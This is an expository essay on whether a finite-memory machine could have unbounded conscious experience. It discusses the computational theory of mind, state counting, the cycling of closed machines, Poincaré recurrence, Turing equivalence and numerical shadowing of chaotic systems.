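# Can a Finite Machine Have Unbounded Experience? Memory, Computation and the Size of the Universe

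## What would it mean for a finite machine to have unbounded experience?

The computational theory of mind is the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. On this view, the material makes no difference in itself, so silicon chips, neurons or a system of pulleys and levers could all support the same mind if they carried out the same computation. Here the theory is taken to cover conscious experience as well as thought. Experience means what it is like to be a creature or machine. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the taste of chocolate and the feeling of a scraped knee as examples.

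Every computer ever built has limited memory, and so does every brain. A machine with limited memory can be in only a finite number of different states. If its experience depends on its computation, it could seemingly have only a finite number of different experiences, however long it ran.

### The puzzle in four steps

1. Experience depends on computation. Two machines that carry out the same computation have the same experience.
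2. Computation needs memory. A machine can carry out only those computations that its memory has room for.
3. Physical memory is finite.
4. So experience is bounded. For any machine that could exist, there is a limit to the experience it can have.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, reached a similar conclusion by counting. Suppose a brain can receive A different inputs at any moment and produce B different outputs, that a second contains K moments, and that nobody lives longer than T seconds. Then there are at most (AB)^(KT) possible lives. Aaronson set K and T at 10^1000 each, to be safe, and the total is still finite. The count doesn't depend on how consciousness works, so it applies even to an immaterial soul. But it treats two lives as the same if their inputs and outputs match, and someone might think that such lives could still feel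 different. It also depends on the limit to lifespan, because without T the number of possible lives is unbounded, even if the brain has a fixed number of possible states. In 2001, three years after writing the essay, Aaronson added a note doubting how much of it he still agreed with.

Each of the four steps is open to question. If experience depends on computation, we still need to know how much of the computation matters, including whether memory that a machine never uses can affect its present experience and whether each experience depends on a mind's entire past. The case for needing unbounded memory looks weaker if a finite machine can stand in for an endless sequence of states, or if a mind only ever needs a fixed number of them. To establish whether physical memory is finite, physicists would have to determine how many states and steps a machine can have, whether finite energy or finite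 time could still support endless experience, and whether the universe is finite. The conclusion depends on what happens to a mind that runs forever on fixed memory and on whether repeating an experience adds to it. A finite universe might also count against the computational theory itself, if minds turned out to need more states than such a universe could hold.

### States, machines and implementation

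A *state* is a complete description of a machine at one moment, including everything in its memory. A *finite-state machine* has a fixed, finite number of possible states, and rules that determine its next state and output from its current state and input. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a small example of a wheel that rotates a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. With the lever off, the wheel moves from position q1 to q2, then to q3, then back to q1. With the lever on, it stays where it is.

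Real computers differ from the wheel in size. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so N bits allow 2^N of them. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of its number of states, which is about 1.6 bits for the wheel. The Manchester computer of 1950 had about 165,000 bits and therefore about 10^50,000 states. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has 64 billion bits, so its number of states is 2 to the power of 64 billion, which is still finite.

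*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) defines it by grouping the system's physical states and pairing each group with a state of the abstract machine. The system implements the machine if, whenever the rules lead from one abstract state to another, being in a physical state paired with the first reliably causes the system to enter one paired with the second. Three lamps wired in a ring, each lighting the next as it goes out, could implement Turing's wheel as well as a wheel does.

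The word "reliably" keeps the definition from being empty. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through a series of temperatures, and an observer could label them 0, 1, 0, 1 and announce that the rock was computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) uses this case to separate two kinds of account. On a simple mapping account the labels are enough. On a causal account they are not, because the sun drives the change and one temperature does not bring about the next. The puzzle about memory presupposes something like the causal account. If labels were enough, anybody could find as many computational states as they liked in a warming rock, and a shortage of memory would limit nothing. (Chalmers also requires the match to hold for states that the system never enters, which raises difficulties of its own.)

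### Unbounded memory and infinite memory

A *Turing machine* is an abstract computer with a finite set of rules and an endless tape. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol from a finite alphabet. A head scans one square at a time and has a finite number of internal settings. At each step, the current setting and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and its next setting. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the rules are a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of settings, Σ is the alphabet, and L and R are left and right. Textbooks usually call the settings "states". A state in the fuller sense defined above also includes the head's position and everything on the tape, so a machine with only two settings can pass through infinitely many states.

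A Turing machine can do so only because its tape never runs out. If the tape were limited to n squares, a machine with k symbols and q settings would have at most q × n × k^n states. For ten squares, two symbols and two settings, that comes to 20,480. A Turing machine with a limited tape is therefore a finite-state machine, however long the tape, and some sums will always have too many digits to fit. Turing wanted to define what a machine can compute at all, and that definition should not exclude a calculation just because it needs more tape than is available. Some functions that a Turing machine can compute would in practice need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

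None of this requires an infinite store. The head writes on one square at each step, so after a million steps it has written on at most a million squares, and the tape held only a finite amount of writing to begin with. The blank squares further out carry no information, so someone could add them as the head approached. Turing wrote that even when a digital computer has an unlimited store, only a finite part is in use, or even exists, at any one time, but "we can imagine more and more being added as required". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing machines* (1998) accordingly calls the tape "potentially infinite". Such memory is *unbounded*, meaning that it is finite at every moment but has no fixed upper limit. By contrast, a tape already covered with infinitely many arbitrary symbols could contain an infinite amount of information from the start, and Chalmers restricts his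 definition to exclude such cases.

Physical computers do not even have unbounded memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a personal computer can mimic any Turing machine only "until it exhausts its limited memory supply", and a plausible model of a biological mind must also have a large but finite memory. Chalmers does not think this matters much in practice, since a tape of 10^200 squares would be enough for any simulation that cognitive scientists could want. He may well be right about cognitive science, but 10^200 squares would still limit the memory of a mind that is supposed to go on forever.

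### Four senses of "unbounded experience"

*Endless duration* is experience that never stops, whether or not it includes anything new. Suppose, absurdly, that the three positions of Turing's wheel came with experiences of red, green and blue. If the wheel ran forever with the lever off, its experience would have endless duration but would only ever include those three colours. This kind of repetition is typical. Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a finite-state machine without input can only run through a single sequence of states that ends in a cycle.

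A mind has *endless novelty* if it never stops having new kinds of experience. This implies endless duration, at least if we measure time by how much experience the mind has had. A machine could have endless novelty without any single moment being especially rich. For example, a Turing machine might write out the whole numbers in turn and have a different experience for each one. It would never repeat an experience, though at every moment it would be working with a finite string of digits.

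But an endless supply of new states does not guarantee new experiences. The *Turing Machines* entry describes a simple machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever on a blank tape. Because the printed part keeps growing, the machine is never in the same complete state twice, even though its head only alternates between two actions. If the machine had experiences and they depended only on the head's activity, it would alternate between two experiences forever.

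*Unlimited richness at one moment* means that a single experience contains endless detail. No digital machine with finite memory seems able to provide this, but an analog one might, since it works with continuous quantities. For example, a mind's experience might depend on the exact position of a needle on a dial, to every decimal place. If the machine ran for only one second, with the needle held still, that second of experience would have unlimited richness without endless duration or endless novelty. The example is relevant to the computational theory because, as Campero and colleagues note, someone who accepts the theory can hold that the computation has to be analog. But Chalmers thinks it unlikely that the workings of any biological system depend on infinite precision, and if he is right, brains are not machines of this kind.

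A mind has *an unlimited range of possible experiences* if there is no limit to how many different experiences it could have, even if it only ever has finitely many. The philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that human thought has this kind of range. On their view, a normal person entertains only finitely many propositions because life is short and memory is limited, and no law of psychology limits which propositions a person could entertain. A machine would have an unlimited range if it could read a number of any length from its tape, have an experience peculiar to that number, and halt. Every run would be finite, so the machine would never have endless duration or endless novelty, but there would be infinitely many different experiences it could have had. Aaronson's count implies that human experience is not unbounded in this sense.

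### No difference in experience without a physical difference

Of the four, the puzzle bears most directly on endless novelty. A fixed number of states limits the kinds of experience a machine can have only if the same state always comes with the same experience. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume that experience cannot differ without some physical difference.

Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Donald Davidson, who brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, wrote that "an object cannot alter in some mental respect without altering in some physical respect" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*, 2005). The reverse need not hold, since two people might feel exactly the same pain while their brains differ in small electrochemical details. So there can be no more kinds of experience than there are physical states, and there could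 be far fewer.

This alone does not set a finite limit, because physical descriptions usually give an ordinary object uncountably many states. A warm rock, for example, could be at any temperature in a continuous range. The computational theory avoids this problem by adding that physical differences that don't affect the computation don't affect the experience either. This requires a strong version of the theory, in which the program specifies every aspect of the experience. The online essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* sets out this version and argues that the theory is probably false. Without the computational theory, a finite limit would have to come from physics, through a limit on how many physical states are really distinct.

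Hardly anybody rejects supervenience outright. Even a follower of Descartes, who takes mind and body to be separate substances, can accept some version of it. People disagree about how strong the connection is. Chalmers thinks there could in principle be a "zombie", a being physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience, and that only the laws of nature prevent it. A connection by natural law is enough to raise the puzzle, since any machine we built would be subject to those laws. Campero and colleagues similarly note that if dualism is true, the right computation might still be sufficient for consciousness by natural law. To avoid the puzzle by denying supervenience, one would have to believe that experience can change while everything physical stays the same, with no law to prevent it.

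More people would object to restricting the assumption to the brain, or to the inside of the machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a hallucination and an accurate perception can involve exactly the same brain activity, so which of the two a person is having depends on the world outside. Externalists, who hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, generalise from cases like this. Chalmers allows a similar exception for knowledge, since someone who knows that it is raining would no longer know it if they were moved to a dry place, whatever was going on in their head. In this way, a finite machine in an ever-changing world could keep entering new mental states without entering any new internal ones. But it would keep having new experiences only if how things feel also depended on the surroundings, and Chalmers argues that how things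 feel depends only on the system's internal causal organisation.

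## What happens to a mind that runs forever on fixed memory?

A machine is *closed* if it takes no input, and *deterministic* if its current state always fixes its next state. If n bits of memory hold everything that affects a closed, deterministic machine's behaviour, it has at most 2^n possible states. Within 2^n steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever.

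### Why a closed machine must repeat itself

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a hole. Let N be the number of possible states, s(0) the starting state and s(t) the state after t steps. The list s(0), s(1), ..., s(N) has N + 1 entries but only N states to fill them, so some state appears twice. Suppose the first repeat comes at step j, when the machine returns to the state it was in at step i. Because the current state fixes the next, s(j+1) is the same as s(i+1), s(j+2) is the same as s(i+2), and so on. The machine therefore goes through the first i steps once, then repeats a cycle of j − i steps forever.

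For example, a machine with three bits of memory can hold any whole number from 0 to 7. One such machine squares its number at each step, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 8 (x → x² + 1 mod 8). Starting from 0, it goes to 1, then 2, then 5. Next comes 5² + 1 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the sequence is 0, 1, 2, 5, 2, 5, and so on. From this start, the machine only ever holds four of the eight possible numbers, and all eight starting numbers lead to the same alternation between 2 and 5.

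In this example the machine never gets back to 0. Wallace (2013), in *Recurrence Theorems*, shows that a finite machine must return to its starting state if its rule is *invertible*, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. The squaring rule is not invertible, because 1 and 5 both lead to 2. Under the invertible rule x → x + 3 mod 8, the machine goes from 0 through 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2 and 5 before returning to 0. Ordinary computers are not invertible, because they overwrite their memory. Once a computer has cleared a memory cell, its state is the same whether the cell used to hold a 0 or a 1. A mind running on such a computer could go through an early period of life that never recurs before entering a cycle that repeats forever.

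The mind would have no way to notice that it was repeating. A state includes everything in memory, so when the state returns, the mind has exactly the same memories as before. If it had been counting the repetitions, the count would have changed and the state would not have repeated.

An outside observer could, in principle, tell whether a computer with finite memory will eventually stop or start repeating itself. Turing's work implies that no general method can determine whether any given program on a machine with unlimited memory will ever stop. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, summarises a published proof that this limit does not apply to computers with finite memory. The observer lists every possible state, runs the computer and ticks off each state as it occurs. The computer must either stop or repeat a state before the number of steps exceeds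 the number of states. For real computers, the list would be far too long to use.

### How long the cycle could be

A machine with 10^15 bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, has 2 to the power of 10^15 possible states, which is about 10 to the power of 301 trillion. A counter that adds one at each step and resets to zero when full would pass through all of them before repeating.

Most rules start repeating long before they have gone through every possible state. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram measured the cycles of cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. A row of 30 cells has about a billion possible arrangements, but among the simplest family of rules, only rule 45 had cycles that stayed close to the maximum length at every size Wolfram tried. A program that only waits can repeat every one or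 two steps, however much memory the machine has.

We can roughly estimate the length of a typical cycle by choosing the rule at random, so that each state's successor is equally likely to be any state. *Random mapping statistics* analyses about twenty properties of such rules. According to *Pseudorandomness and Dynamics of Fermat Quotients* (2010), a random rule on m states runs for about √(πm/2) steps on average before its first repeat. The lead-in and the cycle each make up about √(πm/8) of those steps. For eight states, the formulas give about 3.5 steps before a repeat and a cycle of about 1.8, compared with 4 and 2 for the squaring rule.

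Taking a square root halves the exponent, so with 10^15 bits the typical cycle is about 10 to the power of 150 trillion steps. Writing that number out at one digit per second would take nearly five million years. Making the machine a billion billion times faster would remove only 18 of the 150 trillion digits from its cycle time. Nobody would design a mind by picking its rule at random, so the estimate is only a guide. It does work for some non-random rules. In the same paper, computer tests of a rule from number theory gave averages close to the predicted ones. If the rule is picked at random from only the invertible ones, the average cycle is much longer, at about half of all the possible states.

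These times are very long, but they are finite. Aaronson calls ignoring the limit because it is so distant the "fallacy of the virtually infinite", since a large number is no closer to infinity than a small one. If the mind runs forever, the fraction of its life before the first repeat tends to zero.

### How much memory endless novelty needs

The counting argument also shows how much memory a machine needs. Since n bits allow only 2^n states, a machine that passes through t different states needs at least log2(t) bits. No fixed number of bits is enough for every t. So if the same state always comes with the same experience, a machine can keep having new experiences forever only if its memory keeps growing.

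The memory can grow very slowly, though. Anders Sandberg (1998), in the mailing list post *Re: Life in an Open Universe*, asked how slowly it could grow without the machine falling into a loop. With N bits the machine can go through at most 2^N states before it needs another bit, so memory has to grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Running a million times longer takes about 20 more bits, because 2^20 is about a million. A machine that took a billion steps per second for 10^100 years could avoid repeating a state with fewer than 400 bits. If every bit takes up the same amount of space, the machine's radius needs to grow only as the cube root of the logarithm of the number of steps.

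A counter that adds a digit whenever it fills up achieves this minimum, but it is barely a mind. Like the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, it could keep entering new states without having any new experiences.

In another mailing-list discussion, Bradbury (2002) questioned whether a mind could "occupy" every state of its memory and do something useful from there. Most arrangements of 10^15 bits are presumably gibberish that would not support any thought. The number of different experiences could then be far smaller than 2^n, and a mind might run out of new ones long before it repeated a state. For the same reason, log2(t) bits is only the minimum memory needed for t different experiences, and a mind could need far more.

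Remembering the past takes much more memory than avoiding repetition. Suppose a mind learns one unpredictable bit of information at every step and never forgets any of it. After t steps it needs t bits of memory, so living a million times longer takes a million times as much memory. If its memory grew only logarithmically, it could always be in a new state but would have to forget nearly everything that had happened to it.

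### Randomness and an open environment

The proof that the machine must cycle assumed that it was deterministic and closed. Suppose instead that a three-bit machine tosses a coin at each step and adds 1 to its number for heads or 2 for tails, starting again from 0 after 7. Returning to an earlier number no longer commits it to the same future. If the tosses are truly random, the probability that it ever settles into a cycle is zero. (An ordinary software random-number generator would not have this effect, because it is a deterministic program running in the machine's own memory.)

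But the machine can still hold only eight different numbers, and once it has held them all, it can never reach a new state. In a 2002 online debate about whether life on finite memory would be worth living forever, Curt Adams suggested adding a randomiser to avoid the loop. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: LANL Abstract*, replied that the number of states would still be finite, and would even be smaller, because the randomiser would use some of the machine's resources. Randomness can also make the machine take longer to reach new states. A machine that jumped to any of the eight numbers at random would need about 21 jumps on average to reach them all, whereas the rule x → x + 3 needs seven steps.

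An open environment can also prevent a cycle, but it matters where we draw the machine's boundary. Aaronson counts only the processor and its memory as the machine, and treats everything outside, including hard disks, as a source of input. If the machine has n bits, the environment has m bits, and the two together are closed and deterministic, they have at most 2^(n+m) states and must eventually cycle. If someone keeps plugging in new disks, the combined system can keep entering new states forever, because its memory keeps growing, though outside the machine.

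An input made of only two symbols can go on forever without settling into a cycle. One example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Its term at position n, counting from zero, is 0 if n written in binary has an even number of 1s, and 1 if it has an odd number. Allouche and Shallit explain in *The ubiquitous Prouhet-Thue-Morse sequence* that the mathematician Axel Thue proved that no block of symbols in it ever occurs three times in a row. A sequence that settled into a cycle would repeat the same block forever, so this one never settles into a cycle. Turing's wheel has only three positions, but if somebody worked its lever according to the sequence, letting the wheel turn for each 0 and holding it for each 1, the wheel would never settle into a cycle either.

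Given the binary digits of n, a machine with a single bit of memory can work out the nth term of the sequence by flipping its bit whenever it reads a 1. A closed machine gets no such input, so to produce the whole sequence it would have to keep track of its place, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for that. A growing counter would be enough, so here too the memory need only grow logarithmically.

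### New states and new histories

In 1929 the Dutch chess master Max Euwe used the same sequence to show that a game of chess could last forever. Under a rule of the time, a game was a draw if the same series of moves occurred three times in a row. Players can avoid this by following the sequence, as Allouche and Shallit describe. For each 0, both players move their king's-side knights out and back, and for each 1, they do the same with their queen's-side knights. No series of moves occurs three times in a row, even though the game uses only seven positions.

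A mind with fixed memory could live in much the same way. Every state would be one it had been in before, but the order of the states would never become a simple cycle. A new order could give the mind new experiences only if experience depends on more than the present state.

A mind's experience may depend on a whole stretch of states, as hearing a tune depends on the order of the notes. This would allow many more possible experiences, but their number would still be finite for stretches of any fixed length. A machine with eight states, for example, could go through 8^10, or more than a billion, different stretches of ten steps. For order alone to provide endless novelty, the mind's experience would have to depend on longer and longer stretches of its past. The machine would keep no trace of most of the differences between these stretches, because two histories that end in the same state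 leave exactly the same memories.

### Recurrence in physical systems

Not all physical systems have separate, countable states. The positions and speeds of gas particles, for example, vary continuously, so a gas need never return to exactly the same state. In the late nineteenth century, Henri Poincaré proved that many such systems must still come back arbitrarily close to their starting state.

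According to *The recurrence time in quantum mechanics* (2015), the theorem requires that the possible states occupy a finite volume and that the system's motion preserve volume. This volume is measured in an abstract space with a dimension for each position and each momentum. Preserving volume means that a group of states can change shape as the system evolves, but not size. If both conditions hold, then for any region of this space, all states that start in the region will return to it, except for a set with zero volume.

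Wallace presents the proof as a version of the same counting argument. After one step, all the states in a region that never return to it occupy another area of the same size, after two steps another, and so on. These areas can't overlap to any significant extent, because an overlap would mean some states had returned. Infinitely many areas of equal size can fit into a finite volume only if that size is zero.

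A gas sealed in an isolated box meets the conditions of Poincaré's recurrence theorem in classical mechanics, since the walls confine the particles and the fixed energy limits their speeds. A particle flying off through empty space doesn't meet them, and it never returns. A computer by itself doesn't meet them either, because it draws power and gives off heat. At best the theorem would apply to the computer together with everything it exchanges energy with. Quantum mechanics has a similar theorem, but *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* notes that it fails when the possible energies form a continuous range, as they do in an unbounded system.

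Finney used the phrase "Poincare recursion" for the infinite loop of a mind with finite memory, but the two are different. A closed digital machine returns to exactly the same state and must then repeat what it did before, whereas a continuous system only comes close to its earlier state, and in some systems a tiny difference soon grows large. If experience depends on computation, coming close could be enough to repeat an old experience, and the mind might still live differently afterwards.

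The wait would be extraordinarily long. Poincaré's argument gives no estimate of it, but according to *Thermalization and prethermalization in isolated quantum systems* (2017), the typical time grows exponentially with the size of a classical system, and as the exponential of an exponential for a quantum system.

The theorem also doesn't imply that everything possible will eventually happen. Wallace gives the example of points on the surface of a cylinder, each moving around it at a speed that depends on its height. Every point keeps coming back close to where it started but never changes height. Similarly, the digital rule x → x + 2 mod 8, starting from 0, goes through 2, 4 and 6 and back to 0, and never reaches an odd number. A system eventually gets close to all its possible states only if it satisfies a further condition, which physicists call ergodicity. Without it, a mind running forever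 in a sealed box could keep repeating the same few experiences and never have most of those its memory had room for.

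## Can a finite machine stand in for an endless sequence of states?

A closed machine with fixed memory must eventually repeat itself, but until its memory runs out it can do exactly what a machine with unlimited memory would do. For example, a counter with 64 bits of memory can show 2^64 different numbers, or about 18 billion billion. If it starts at zero and adds one a billion times a second, it will match an ideal counter with unlimited digits for about 585 years. At the next step, the ideal counter moves on to 2^64 and the 64-bit counter goes back to zero.

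### Exact agreement until the memory runs out

A finite machine can also reproduce the first t steps of any Turing machine. The head moves at most one square per step, so if we cut off the tape t squares from its starting position on each side, the machine will still read and write the same symbols for those t steps. It lacks only tape that the head has not reached, and whether that could affect a mind's experience is a separate question.

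Machines differ by design in what they do when memory runs out. Many programs stop with an error. The 64-bit counter keeps going and stays partly right, because it always shows the last 64 binary digits of the ideal counter's number. An old car's odometer likewise still shows the last digits of the mileage after passing its maximum.

A calculation that finishes never needs unlimited memory. Edsger Dijkstra's *On avoiding the infinite* makes this point while looking for a middle way between treating computers as finite-state machines and treating their memory as infinite. If a deterministic program finishes, it has handled only finitely many numbers, and its starting state determines how large they get. We could therefore, in principle, have chosen a large enough finite machine beforehand. Dijkstra extended the argument to programs that make arbitrary choices, provided that each choice has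 a fixed number of options and the number of steps has a limit. If a program could pick any whole number in one step, each run would still need only finite memory, but no fixed amount would be enough for every run.

We can't always work out how much memory a program needs. Suppose we had a general method for calculating how much it would need if it was going to finish. We could then run any program on a machine with that much memory and wait for it to finish, repeat a state or run out of memory. In the second and third cases, we would know that it would never finish. But Turing showed that there is no general test for whether a program will finish on a machine with unlimited memory, so there can't be a general method for calculating the memory it needs.

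### Close to an endless sequence, but never equal to it

One way to measure how close two sequences are is to count the entries they share before they first differ. If they share the first k entries and then differ, the distance between them is 2^-k. If they never differ, the distance is zero. A three-bit counter agrees with the ideal counter on the eight numbers from 0 to 7, so its distance from the ideal is 2^-8, or 1/256. A four-bit counter agrees on sixteen numbers, so its distance is 2^-16, or 1/65,536. Each extra bit doubles the number of shared entries and squares the distance.

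We can make the distance as small as we like by adding bits, and in this sense the ideal counter is the limit of the finite ones. A participant on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for mathematicians, suggested defining an "approximate Turing machine" along these lines, as a machine with finite memory whose behaviour approaches that of a real Turing machine as the memory grows. But the limit of a sequence need not belong to the sequence. For example, the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on get as close to zero as we like, but none of them is zero.

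This measure of distance also ignores everything after the first difference. The 64-bit counter agrees with the ideal one for 585 years and then shows the wrong number forever after. By this measure the two are extremely close, which is reasonable if we only care about the first few centuries.

Two claims about finite machines are easy to confuse here:

- For every length k, there is a finite machine that matches the first k steps of the sequence.
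- There is a finite machine that, for every length k, matches the first k steps of the sequence.

The two statements use nearly the same words in a different order. In logical notation, the first begins ∀k ∃M ("for every k, there is a finite machine M") and the second begins ∃M ∀k ("there is a finite machine M such that, for every k"). The same change of order turns the true statement "for every whole number there is a larger one" into the false statement "there is a whole number larger than every whole number".

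For the ideal counter, the first claim is true because we can choose the machine after learning the length. If someone asks for a million steps, 20 bits are enough. The second claim is false because it requires us to choose the machine first. A machine with n bits must repeat a state within 2^n steps, so it can't match 2^n + 1 steps of a sequence that never repeats. For a sequence that settles into a cycle, like 0, 1, 0, 1, both claims are true.

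The first claim is true of any sequence, including those that no program can generate. A machine could match the first thousand entries by storing them and reading them out in order. To match the next thousand, we would need to know what they were. The counter is different because its rule for adding one stays the same however many digits it has.

### Can a finite device be Turing-equivalent?

A computer is *Turing-equivalent* if it can compute everything that a Turing machine can. Members of the online forum LessWrong argued in March 2025 about whether any physical device meets this description. In *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, Noosphere89 (2025) shared an essay arguing that one can. On this view, "unbounded memory" means only that the machine's *descriptor*, the specification of its program and rules, sets no limit on memory, though the laws of physics may still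 set one. For example, a single program can count to any number if it has enough memory, whereas a finite-state machine has a fixed list of states in its specification and needs a new list to count further. Akhlaghpour (2020), quoted in the online notes *Turing machines, completeness, and equivalence*, similarly thinks it "deeply mistaken" to regard Turing-equivalent computers as physically unrealistic.

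A commenter called jbash disagreed, because nobody can buy unlimited tape, and time, energy and the machine's tolerance for wear are limited too. The definition of the programming language Lisp sets no limit on the length of a list, but a Lisp program that keeps making a list longer will crash on any actual computer. Another commenter, β-redex, added the pigeonhole proof that any such computer must eventually halt or loop. Noosphere89 replied that the same code would still work on a bigger computer, and eventually described the disagreement with jbash as "basically a definitional dispute".

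Both sides could be correct, because Noosphere89 was talking about programs and jbash was talking about devices. A single program can count to any given length if it has enough memory, and the amount it needs is always finite. But no program with a fixed amount of memory can count to every length. The post's title asks about a "finite physical device", so jbash has the better case on the question as worded. The textbook *Computer Science*, by Robert Sedgewick and Kevin Wayne, similarly says that a laptop is technically an enormous finite-state machine, though its memory is nearly limitless in practice if we count the internet.

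But Noosphere89's distinction is still useful, because some programs can use extra memory and others can't. Suppose we run two counting programs on a laptop. One stores its number in a fixed block of 64 bits, and it will go back to zero after 585 years however much memory we add. The other adds a digit whenever it needs one. It can count until it fills the laptop's memory, and if we add more before then, it can continue without any change to its rules.

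Hardware can impose a fixed limit in the same way. As jbash pointed out, a program for the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, can't use more than 64 kilobytes of memory at once. The processor identifies each memory location by a 16-bit number, and there are only 65,536 such numbers. A modern processor with 64-bit addresses has the same kind of limit, but a much higher one. A Turing machine avoids the problem because it doesn't use addresses. Its head moves one square at a time, so the same finite set of rules works on a tape of any length. Here, memory is *extendable* if a machine can use any added memory to continue the same computation, however much it already has.

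### Rounding and chaos

The sequences so far have all been digital, with clearly separate states. Turing thought that, strictly speaking, no physical machine has such states, because "everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through intermediate positions between off and on, though we can ignore them for most purposes. Turing also accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error about the size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to the size of the next.

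A digital computer that simulates a continuous system has to round its numbers, and in a chaotic system a small rounding error grows exponentially. One of the simplest chaotic rules takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). If two starting numbers differ by 0.0001, the difference doubles at every step and is about 0.1 after ten steps. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi point out in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (1987) that if errors double at each step, a calculation with 50-bit accuracy will bear no relation to the true trajectory after about 50 steps.

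An extra bit doubles the time for which a counter agrees with the ideal, but it gives a simulation of the doubling rule only one more accurate step. At a billion steps a second, the simulation would need about 4,000 terabytes for a single number to stay accurate for a year. Some finite precision is enough for any finite time, but no fixed precision is enough for all time.

Turbulent fluids are a more realistic example. Liao (2026), in *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence*, proved that if a flow starts out symmetrical and the force on it has the same symmetry, an exact solution of the standard equations stays symmetrical forever, provided it remains smooth enough. This gives a way to check a simulation without knowing the exact solution. Standard simulations soon lose the symmetry because rounding errors grow until they are as large as the flow itself.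 Simulations with much higher precision kept the symmetry throughout the finite period they covered.

### When a rounded trajectory stays near a true one

A simulation that has drifted from its intended trajectory may still be close to another one. In what mathematicians call *shadowing*, a true trajectory with a slightly different starting point stays near the computed one at every step.

The doubling rule shows how this is possible. Suppose a computer applies the rule for a thousand steps and makes an error of at most ε each time. We can work backwards from the last number it produced, halving instead of doubling, and choosing at each step whichever of the two possible earlier numbers is nearer to the computed one. Because halving shrinks errors, the numbers we get differ from the computed ones by at most ε/2 one step back, at most 3ε/4 two steps back, and less than ε however far back we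 go. These numbers form a true trajectory that stays within ε of the computed one for all thousand steps, though it starts at a slightly different number from the one we typed in.

A system has the *shadowing property* if this can always be done to any accuracy. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) defines this to mean that for every distance β there is an error size α such that any computed trajectory with errors no larger than α at each step stays within β of a true one. Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved that *uniformly hyperbolic* systems have this property, and for them the shadow lasts for all time. Roughly, these are systems in which small differences either grow or shrink exponentially, depending on their direction. But according to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020), most chaotic systems of physical interest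 are not hyperbolic. In such systems the shadow can end at a point called a glitch, where the true and computed trajectories diverge.

Hammel and colleagues proved that shadows can still last a long time in systems that are not hyperbolic. For the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), with r = 3.8 and a starting value of 0.4, they showed that a true trajectory stays within 10^-8 of the computed one for ten million steps. Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, tested this result on a modern computer and concluded that it no longer held. They calculated the map using two formulas that are algebraically the same but round differently, and by step 51 the results were too far apart for both to be within 10^-8 of the true trajectory from 0.4. Under the theorem, however, the shadow can start slightly away from 0.4, so their test confirms that the map is chaotic but doesn't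 refute the theorem.

Ten million steps is long for a numerical experiment, but a computer running a billion steps a second finishes them in a hundredth of a second. Even a shadow that lasts forever may be an atypical trajectory. Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, illustrates this with the doubling rule. With three binary digits, a computer that starts at 5/8 goes to 1/4, then 1/2, then 0, where it stays. With 50 digits, it reaches 0 within 50 steps. These trajectories are exact, because doubling introduces no rounding error, but almost every starting point between 0 and 1 leads to a trajectory that wanders around the whole interval and never settles down.

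Lanford also tested two other chaotic rules in standard double-precision arithmetic, using 1,000 random starting points for each. For the first rule, x → 2x + 0.5x(1 − x) mod 1, all 1,000 trajectories ended in one of seven cycles. The longest had about 88 million steps, which a computer running a billion steps a second would complete in less than a tenth of a second. The cycles used only a tiny fraction of the about 10^16 numbers the computer could represent, roughly as the square-root estimate for random rules would suggest. For the second rule, x → 1 − 2x², 890 of the 1,000 trajectories got stuck at a single number, although a typical true trajectory never does.

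Lanford divided the interval into 200 parts and counted how often the most common cycle of the first rule visited each. The resulting distribution was almost indistinguishable from that of a typical true trajectory. A finite machine can therefore get the long-run proportions right even though it repeats a loop. That is good enough for estimating averages, but the loop doesn't produce any new states.

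### What this means for a mind

Suppose an ideal Turing machine runs the digital computation of a mind that never stops having new experiences. For any finite period, whether a century or a billion years, some machine with finite memory would go through the same steps. According to the computational theory, it would also have the same experiences, provided the tape that the Turing machine hasn't reached makes no difference. The mind couldn't tell from its experience how much memory was left unless it had some way of checking, just as a counter showing 5 doesn't reveal whether it has three bits or 64.

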